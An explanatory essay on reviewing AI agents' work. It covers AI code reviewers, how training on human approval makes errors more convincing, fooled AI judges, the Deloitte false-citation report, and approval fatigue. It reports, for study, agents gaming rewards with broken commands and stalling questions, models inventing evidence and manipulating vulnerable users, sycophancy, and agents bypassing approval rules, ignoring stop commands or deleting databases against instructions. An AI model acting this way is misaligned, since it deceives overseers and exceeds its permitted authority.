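In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique ChatGPT's code for the people checking it. It found bugs that people missed, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Modern AI reviewers can search a whole project and run its code, and they have improved quickly.

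Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had later confirmed, and the bug counted as found only if the reviewer mentioned it in its first five comments. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier, at an average cost of about $3 per review.

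The paper also reports that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. Yang and colleagues drew half the bugs from those that human reviewers had caught before merging and half from those that reviewers had missed, so people scored 50% by design. The AI found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, or 32.1% of all the bugs, which brings the combined total to 82.1%. The 64.2% is the more informative figure because it shows what an AI reviewer might add to a human review.

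AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the diff. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private projects, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the software to find. They sometimes relied on a misleading description of the change, as a human reviewer might. The test didn't count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

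The results are less impressive for changes that have already passed tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but by stricter standards 55 were wrong. At their high effort setting, the models did as follows:

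| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 | 1 cent |

At low effort they accepted between 65% and 78% of the wrong changes. If about 17% of incoming changes are wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, review by Opus 5.5 at high effort would reduce the share of wrong changes among those accepted to 9%. This is a real gain for 12 cents, but the model is not good enough to replace a human reviewer where errors have serious consequences.

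The models may have done better than these figures suggest, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Accepting those changes might have been reasonable. The lead author's company makes a tool that uses AI reviewers, although the conclusion that none of the settings is a strong safeguard does little to serve the company's interests.

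An AI reviewer's comments also have to help the people who read them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Many of the unused AI suggestions may have been wrong or trivial, but developers who get used to ignoring them could easily ignore a good one.

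### When two models agree

One interviewed developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Whether that confidence is justified depends on why the agents might be wrong.

If 167 of 1,000 changes are wrong and a reviewer, like Opus 5.5, accepts 45% of the wrong ones, about 76 get through. A second reviewer that is equally good, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, will accept 45% of those 76, leaving about 35. But if it misses errors for the same reasons as the first, all 76 will remain. When both reviewers approve a change, the developer can't tell from their agreement alone whether their mistakes are related.

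Asking the same model for a second review is the clearest case of shared mistakes. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus 5.5's reviews, and the verdict was the same each time. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%, but a second opinion from the same model still adds little.

Two different models can share a mistake because they learned from much of the same public code. Without seeing the project, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in Django's official fixes that it could not have copied from the problem description. It had probably seen many of those fixes in training. Reviews that drew on memorized fixes accepted 71% of wrong changes, while other reviews accepted 46%. Harder problems could explain some of this gap, but a model may well approve a change because it resembles a fix from its training data.

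Models can also share a mistake because they lack the same information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short functions. Some were bugs only because they broke a convention outside the code. One function marked an aircraft as due for maintenance only after it had reached its limits on both flying hours and flights, when the rule was that either limit should be enough. Nothing in the code showed which was right. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how easily a reviewer could infer the rule from the code and on which company's models reviewed it. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little by themselves.

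A reviewer from a different model family is therefore worth trying, but one with different information is more useful. At the tool-hire shop, ten models that read only the diff could all approve the new line, while the employee who handles cancellations might object at once, even if they can't read code.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one model approves a change and another rejects it, at least one is wrong, and the developer has a specific point to investigate.

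### Independent tests and smaller changes

A test is more useful when its author works from what the software should do and hasn't seen the agent's code. The owner of the tool-hire shop could list a few examples before the agent starts: same-day return, $30; three days, $90; cancelled booking, $0. A developer or a second agent could turn these into tests, and the cancellation test would fail on the agent's change. But a second agent given only the original request may leave out cancellations, as the first did.

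Stronger tests find errors that ordinary ones miss. Shen and colleagues found that 18.6% of 14,446 agent-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified failed stricter tests. The developers of those tests could work from the official fix, which a team facing a new problem does not have. Correct changes could also fail these tests. Of the 60 failed changes that Shen and colleagues began with, they later reclassified eight as correct because the test was broken or required a detail that nobody had asked for. When code fails an independent test, someone still has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

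Smaller changes give the reviewer less to read. Several of the developers interviewed split work into pieces that they could test separately, which also left the agent fewer decisions to make. AI reviewers also find more bugs in smaller changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents, found that some agents introduced more quality problems than others mainly because they wrote larger changes.

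But the change to the hire charge was only one line long. Making a change smaller doesn't reduce the amount of other code that depends on it, and splitting a large change into ten pieces can hide a conflict between two of them. For the hire charge, the reviewer would do better to search the project for every place that sets or reads the return date. The search takes seconds and would find the cancellation code.

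An AI reviewer can run the same search. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to explore more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%, far less than the cost of using several agents. The person who approves the change should still look at the search results, since a model can find the cancellation code and fail to see why it matters. Checking them is much easier before the merge than after the shop has charged its customers.

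## Training on human approval: how wrong answers become more convincing

If the owner of the tool-hire shop accepts the agent's change to the hire charge, customers who cancel will pay for a day they didn't use. The approval can do further harm if the company behind the agent uses it to train the next version, which then learns from the owner's mistake as well as good judgments.

### From approval to reward

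Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on people's judgments. People first judge many of the model's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because people are too slow to judge every output that training needs. The main model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Nobody has to establish which outputs are correct, so the reward model also learns to give high scores to the mistakes that people tend to approve.

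Developers can use reviewers' decisions about finished work as the judgments in the first step, or turn them directly into rewards. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain of Cursor, which makes a code editor, describe training a code-suggestion model on which suggestions users accept and reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor also trains its coding agent on users' reactions, and measures progress partly by how often the agent's edits stay in the user's code. That measure is sensible, but it would miss an error like the faulty hire charge, which would stay in the code until a customer complained.

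According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the agent learned to get around this system by issuing broken commands, which avoided bad rewards, and by asking needless questions to put off edits. Cursor could notice these habits because they annoyed users, but more plausible errors would not annoy anyone at first.

### What the reviewers' filter lets through

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain obvious errors and 100 contain plausible ones. Reviewers find 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the plausible ones, and they approve every correct output.

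| Output | Produced | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Plausible error | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Obvious error | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Review leaves 90 errors, and 80 of them are plausible. The share of errors that are plausible rises from 50% before review to 89% after it, although the agent has not changed.

Now suppose the developer trains a new version to imitate the approved outputs, and it reproduces their mix of correct answers and errors exactly. Its next 1,000 outputs will contain about 90 plausible errors and 11 obvious ones. After another round of review and training, 1,000 outputs will contain about 74 plausible errors and one obvious one. Training on approval has raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but the reviewers' overall detection rate has fallen from 55% to 21%, even though they still catch each kind of error at the same rate as at the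 start.

Reinforcement learning can even make plausible errors more common. Many methods compare each output's reward with the average for several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent never finds the right account for a certain bill, and half of its attempts are plausible errors and half obvious ones. With the approval rates in the table, the average reward is 0.45. Plausible errors get 0.8 on average and obvious ones 0.1, so training encourages the plausible errors and discourages the obvious ones, but the agent still can't find the right account.

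When the agent does sometimes find the right answer, the outcome depends on

J = approval rate for right answers − approval rate for wrong answers

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this process mathematically and finds that training drives out wrong answers if J is above zero and lets them take over if J is below zero. In the example, J is 0.9 for obvious errors and only 0.2 for plausible ones, so the plausible ones disappear much more slowly. For the wholesaler's cold room, J could even be negative. The correct account, "equipment", looks odd next to a bill for "refrigeration works", so a bookkeeper might approve it 70% of the time but approve "repairs" 80% of the time. Training on those approvals would teach the agent to choose "repairs".

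Training makes whatever people approved more frequent, so none of this requires the agent to intend to deceive, to know what the reviewer can see, or even to know that there is a reviewer.

### The 2024 experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training on human approval affected people's ability to find errors. The two models it used were small and are now long out of date.

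In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken perhaps 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had screened the evaluators and paid them more for correct judgments.

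The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for the simple tests that evaluators tend to write.

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
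|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three. The share of wrong programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52% after training, although they spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model. The comparison of wrong answers used only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which tasks it failed can't explain the fall.

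The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after this training, but afterward its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test an evaluator tried. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong approvals rose much less, so the flawed reward seems to have been the main cause.

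### A dispute about missing evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. They found that it cut the passages short during training, which by their estimate made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passages. The main model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

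They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer main model (Llama 3.1) and the full passages. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the new model learned little, but it didn't become less accurate as its reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

This repeat covered one of the three set-ups and did not include human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task, which had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with limited information. But the team's paper never mentioned this, and a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer.

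The criticism is convincing, and the increases in the table are a poor guide to what RLHF normally does. They may better reflect what happens when people review an agent's work, because reviewers often lack evidence. A bookkeeper who never sees the contractor's quotation is in the same position as a reward model that never sees the passage. Arguments that the language model learned to make to that reward model also fooled people who had the passage but too little time to read it.

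Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, but they distinguish feedback from paid annotators, which the experiment was about, from feedback from users, which they say has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. Carroll had already studied user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. A check of random conversations would mostly have found good behaviour.

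In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Flattery is easier to notice than a wrong account code, but the case shows that training on user approval can make a widely used model worse.

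### Newer models and AI judges

Developers increasingly replace human evaluators with an AI judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model solve school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and then train on those judgments. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other companies were also fooled by the wrong answers. A panel of three models whose approval had to be unanimous still approved 55% of them.

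Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason normally, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points, and there was no gap on a set of factual questions. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest in tasks that a model often fails. Better models make fewer mistakes in routine work, which leaves less room for a gap, but developers keep giving them harder work.

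The same pattern appeared without any training when Zhou generated several answers and kept the one the judge liked best. The judge had picked out convincing errors that were already among those answers, so the pattern did not depend on a model learning to deceive.

A reviewer's false rule can affect far more of a model's answers than an occasional slip does. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used AI judges to train two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. In a training set of 750 questions, one strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire.

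To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a less strict version and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Refusals rose from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem because the judges had the same doubt. The changed verdicts were wrong rejections, so the experiment doesn't show that wrong approvals spread as easily. It does suggest that a bookkeeper who consistently rejects "equipment" for refrigeration contractors could do more damage than one who occasionally clicks the wrong button.

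### Rewards from tests and known answers

Developers can avoid relying on human approval if a program can check the result. They can reward code that passes its tests, or a mathematical answer that matches a known one. But if the tests are incomplete and miss an error, developers will reward the same wrong program every time it appears, much as they would if they relied on a reviewer with a blind spot.

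Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with either about three tests per task or about a hundred different ones. When the main model was trained with the smaller set, roughly half of the programs that passed it but failed the larger set were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger set. Yet the models trained with the smaller set did only 0.2 percentage points worse on new tasks, and wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training. This is reassuring, though the models were tiny by current standards and the training was short.

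Checking errors can do much more harm if a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to a program that checked arithmetic. Random faults mostly slowed training. Another fault made the checker accept answers that were only close to correct. This was the nearest equivalent to a lenient reviewer. Within about 50 steps the checker was approving almost everything, and the model stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text and make up the result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

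Checkers that compare answers with a key more often make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. They had often been rejected because of a difference in format or notation. The key can also be wrong, particularly if it consists of answers that reviewers have approved, and much office work, such as choosing an account for a vague bill, has no key.

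### Judges who answer first

An AI judge does better when its work is closer to an independent check. When Zhou's judge was told to recalculate each answer, it still approved 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it approved 1.2%, even though the answer under review was still visible to it. Zhou then used this kind of judge for training, and wrong approvals stayed at zero.

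Such a judge can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can approve at most 7% of the wrong answers, while one that solves 60% can approve up to 40%. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, such as numbers or account codes, so it would be much harder to apply to a report or a large code change.

Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which this cut the average number of wrong approvals during training from 655 to 42. But a new search found tricks that fooled the improved judges about 9% to 31% of the time. The review found only seven studies that tested such defences during actual training, each on one task or a few models.

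### Waiting to see what happens

A reviewer who knows the outcome doesn't have to guess whether an answer will prove right. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. A language model played the customer and chose a product on the chatbot's advice. In one version of the training, it rated the advice immediately. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution the customer needed.

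Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings but clearly different later ones, so a company that collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

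The shop was a simple case, because each purchase either met the stated requirement or didn't. People who bought nothing didn't find out whether they had missed a suitable product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect. For example, if a bank refuses the wholesaler a loan, the cold-room entry may be one of a dozen reasons.

Developers could use real outcomes instead by changing an approval to a rejection when an error comes to light. Suppose, in the earlier example, 30 of the 80 plausible errors that reviewers approved come to light within a year. The approval rate for plausible errors then falls from 80% to 50%, and J rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so training discourages these errors more strongly. But the developer has to wait a year for these labels, and by then a newer model may have replaced the agent.

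The other 50 errors still count as good work. To catch errors like these, the developer could train on independent checks of a random sample, though each check would take far more effort than recording a click on "approve".

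## A published report and other actions already taken: what the timing of review changes

A developer who waits for real outcomes learns which answers were wrong, but other people may rely on those answers in the meantime. From July to October 2025, an Australian government website hosted a consultancy report that cited books and articles that did not exist.

### False sources in a government report

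In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers on benefits who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025 under a contract worth about A$440,000.

In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) described two uses of AI. The client had agreed to the first, in which a tool based on ChatGPT helped to analyse the framework's computer code. Just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI tool, to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte's staff put the output into the report themselves, so neither tool was acting as an agent. But the case shows what can happen when a check before publication fails and the next check comes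 after publication.

Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law list the false citations. Six footnotes cited a book about Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, that the report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, and another footnote cited a second book under her name. Neither book exists, and a 2012 article attributed to Carolyn Adams apparently doesn't either. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title.

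The report also attributed two sentences to a judge in a well-known case about unlawful benefit debts, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court order. The order contains neither the sentences nor those paragraphs. The report misspelled the judge's name and cited the case by the reference number of an unrelated migration dispute.

In the Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025), Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he alerted the media to the false references. On 22 August, after a journalist asked questions, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation. Deloitte then reviewed the whole document and also had to rewrite its summary of the court case.

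The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the contract. A department spokesperson later confirmed the refund to CFO Dive. The corrected report went online on 3 October. Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations had not changed.

Correcting the citations did not settle whether the sources supported the text. Deloitte replaced all six references to the nonexistent Centrelink book with the same real chapter, which Crawford co-wrote, and gave no page numbers. The published letters don't show whether that chapter was already on the team's source list. If it was, the AI tool may have garbled a genuine reference; otherwise, Deloitte had found a source for claims it had already written. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report, *Targeted Compliance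 Framework Assurance Review* (2025), again on 3 February 2026, and its web page for the report doesn't explain what was wrong that time.

### What the reviewers looked at

The department had looked at a draft before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues", nine about broken web links and three about page numbers. The false references to Crawford and Adams in the published version had no web links, so testing links would not have exposed them. The official would have had to search for the Centrelink book to discover that it didn't exist.

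Less is known about Deloitte's own review. The firm told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it, and that the review "corrected some errors" but missed others. On 14 October 2025, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". These statements can both be true if staff checked the output less thoroughly than the firm's rules required.

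The reviewers may have fallen for automation bias, but this is only an inference. They may instead have had too little time, or each may have assumed that someone else had checked the sources. The AI had been asked to put the citations into a standard style, so a reviewer who checked the style would have found it mostly correct.

The department's later check, which went through the sources one by one, is more informative. Officials marked each reference either "accurate" or "review required". The report cited the same ombudsman's report five times as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. Officials caught the mistake three times but marked the reference accurate twice, even though they already knew that the document contained false references and were looking for them.

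### How errors spread and chances to intervene disappear

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under several. Four of the kinds concern what happens after something has gone wrong. They also recorded whether a person took part at each step or the agent mostly led the work.

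| Failure | Incidents | Incidents where the agent led |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or people | 152 | 38 |
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or take over failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

These are counts of reported cases, so they can't show how often agents fail. An error that nobody discovers can't appear in such a collection, so the 152 are errors that people noticed late. Deloitte's report is one of these cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute its false references to the tool chain, but Deloitte says that tool analysed computer code and the citation errors came from the later formatting.

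An unnoticed error can spread to many other pieces of work. An agent from Lovable, a service that builds apps from users' descriptions, wrote a reversed login check that let strangers in and kept legitimate users out. The publishing process did not catch the error, and more than 170 apps went online with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. A reviewer who found the error in the first app could have prevented the rest, but once the apps were online, someone had to find and repair every copy.

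In the second group of incidents, people can see the problem but can't act in time. A coding agent at a company called PocketOS deleted the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds, too fast for any reviewer to read the command, understand it and stop it. The agent had used an access token, a kind of password for software, that the company needed only for managing web domains but that also allowed deletion. A token without that permission would have prevented the loss, even with nobody watching.

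Even a person watching an agent may be unable to stop it in time. One user saw an agent deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. An organisation that relies on live monitoring should test its stop button while an agent is working.

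### Where errors enter a long run

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). At the median, the first error that led to the failure came 18% of the way through the run, and another 67% of the run passed before the failure became visible. In a run of 50 steps, that error would occur at about step 9, so a reviewer who read only the last few steps would see its effects but miss the error itself.

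In 68 of the 95 runs, some message or observation in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

The researchers also judged which controls could have detected the error and acted on the part of the work it affected.

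| Control | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed before the work starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or websites | 43% |
| Human review | 33% |

This ranking is tentative because an AI model, Claude, did the classification, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. No person independently checked its records, although in 59% of the runs that already had a human label, it placed the start of the error within one step of that label. A reviewer who could have reached an error might still have missed it, so the 33% isn't a detection rate.

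Agents also miss plausible errors more often than obvious ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made agents' tools return faulty results. The agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked normal.

### Why going back does not undo a payment

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's memory and files that an operator can restore after a failure. Restoring one would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

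Restoring a checkpoint also leaves everything outside the agent unchanged. Suppose the food wholesaler's agent pays the $6,200 refrigeration bill at 10:00 and crashes at 10:05, and the operator restores the checkpoint from 9:55. The contractor still has the money, but the agent now has no record of the payment, so it treats the bill as unpaid and pays it again.

None of the 95 runs involved a payment, and in 92 of them the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system. The evidence of repeated payments and actions comes from other research that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite. In one security analysis, restoring an agent led to a double payment. In another test, leading models repeated an action 56% to 74% of the time when it was already under way.

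If each request carries a unique reference, banks and other services can prevent many repeats by ignoring any later request with the same reference. In the second test, adding these references cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The software around the agent should assign the reference and keep it outside the checkpoint. An agent that writes the request again may word it differently, which would change a reference based on the wording.

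The wholesaler can reverse the first payment only by taking a new action, such as asking the contractor for a refund. That can fail, for example if the contractor disputes the bill or has gone out of business.

### Three degrees of reversibility

| Type of action | Example | What undoing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Posting a bill to the wrong account in a month that is still open | One correcting entry |
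| Reversible at a cost | Publishing a report with false sources | A new review, a replacement and perhaps a refund, while some readers keep the old copy |
| Irreversible | Sending customers' records to an outsider | Nothing can make the outsider forget them |

In the third example, reported by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left.

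An action can also become harder to reverse over time. Suppose that on Monday the food wholesaler receives 40 cases of olive oil, each holding 12 bottles, and its agent records 480 cases. On Tuesday the ordering software skips the weekly order because the record shows plenty of oil in stock. On Wednesday a salesperson promises 100 cases to a restaurant chain. On Friday the bookkeeper compares the entry with the delivery note and corrects it in less than a minute. The stock record is now right, but the wholesaler has missed its weekly order and is 60 cases short of what it promised.

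If errors are equally likely at any time, an error goes unreviewed on average for half the interval between reviews, which is two and a half days if reviews happen every five working days. If four later actions a day use a typical stock record, about ten will have used the wrong figure before the review. A daily review would reduce this to about two, and the bookkeeper would still read the same number of entries over the week.

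A repeated mistake, such as recording machine purchases as repairs, is harder to see in daily review than in a larger batch. The bookkeeper could check stock and payments daily, since other work soon depends on them, and review the week's account codes together on Friday. Changing the timing doesn't help with an error that the bookkeeper wouldn't recognise anyway.

### The case for approval before the action

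If errors become harder to correct with time, the obvious remedy is to require a person's approval before the agent acts. Rejecting a payment is much easier than recovering it, and for an irreversible action, that approval is a person's last chance to prevent the harm.

Collections of incidents make approval look worse than it is, because they include cases where approval failed but almost none where it worked. If an employee had refused to let the agent export the 45,000 records, there would have been no incident to report.

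But even timely approval can miss errors. The department's officials saw a draft of Deloitte's report three days before the final version, when correcting it would have been easy, and their list dealt with links and page numbers. They needed to look up the sources, and they would still have needed to if they had seen the draft earlier.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe other ways an approval step can fail. The agent may skip it, or the organisation may not have required approval for the action that mattered. An agent can also inherit a person's authority. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, working with an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt part of a service, which was then unavailable in mainland China for about 13 hours.

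### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep receiving requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. One reason is that users are trying to finish their own task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to interrupt users only at carefully chosen points, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Their paper doesn't measure how quickly approval gets worse.

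Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, made a similar criticism in an interview with The Register. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to start well, but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compared them to hospital staff who hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. The comparison is good because most requests from a competent agent are also harmless, and it fits the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

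Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it acted for, and that person remains responsible for the result. Automated limits and narrow permissions replace the approver. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each action. Being responsible for the result may make people more careful when they set up an agent, but it doesn't help them notice a wrong account code. Amazon tightened its own review requirements after the Kiro outage.

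Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approvals about twice as often as new users, which is some evidence of fatigue. Many people therefore deal with frequent approval requests by turning them off, although some will have done so because they had come to trust the agent.

The share of requests that users accept is a poor measure of how well they catch harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful. A perfect approver accepts 98%, one who catches half of the harmful requests accepts 99%, and one who never reads anything accepts 100%. A company that knows only that its staff accept 99% of requests can't tell how many harmful ones they miss. To find out, it would have to plant some harmful requests and count the refusals.

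### Delays, drafts and limits

Asking for fewer approvals gives people more time for each one. Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 1,000 actions a week and the bookkeeper has five hours to check them. Approving every action would leave 18 seconds for each. Now suppose about eight of the actions are irreversible, close to the 0.8% Anthropic found among its customers' agents, and another 42 would be expensive to reverse. The bookkeeper could spend six minutes on each of those 50 and review the rest later.

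This depends on someone sorting the actions correctly in advance. PocketOS would have had no reason to require approval for work with a token for managing domains, because nobody seems to have realised that the token could delete the database. The sorting should be based on what the agent's access permits, not on the task description. The software must also enforce the rule. A company founder had repeatedly told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, but it deleted the company's live database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe that an agent weighs such an instruction against its other instructions, so the instruction doesn't reliably stop it.

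With delayed posting, the agent prepares a payment and the software holds it for, say, two days before sending it. New evidence, such as the contractor's quotation, can arrive in that time, and nobody has to approve the payments that go through. But if nobody looks during those two days, the delay only postpones the error. People outside the company won't complain during the wait either, because nothing has happened to them yet. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a research system called Cordon that makes better use of the wait. It holds all of a task's outgoing actions and releases them only after software has checked them together.

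A draft isn't final until someone posts or sends it. Drafts suit letters and reports, which people can improve as well as accept or reject. They work less well in bulk, since a bookkeeper with 200 draft entries may post them all at once without checking each one. A draft can also influence people before it is final. A manager might read the draft accounts and start planning around the profit figure.

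Spending limits need no attention once someone has set them. A limit of $5,000 per payment would stop the refrigeration bill but allow 50 wrong payments of $3,000, or $150,000 in total, so the company also needs a weekly limit. But many harmful actions involve no payment, so spending limits can't prevent them. For example, one agent that was exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

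A mixture of arrangements would probably suit the wholesaler best. The agent could post account codes immediately, because they are easy to change until the month closes. Payments could wait two days, with limits on each payment and on the weekly total. The bookkeeper would approve anything irreversible and any change to a supplier's bank details, since later payments depend on them.

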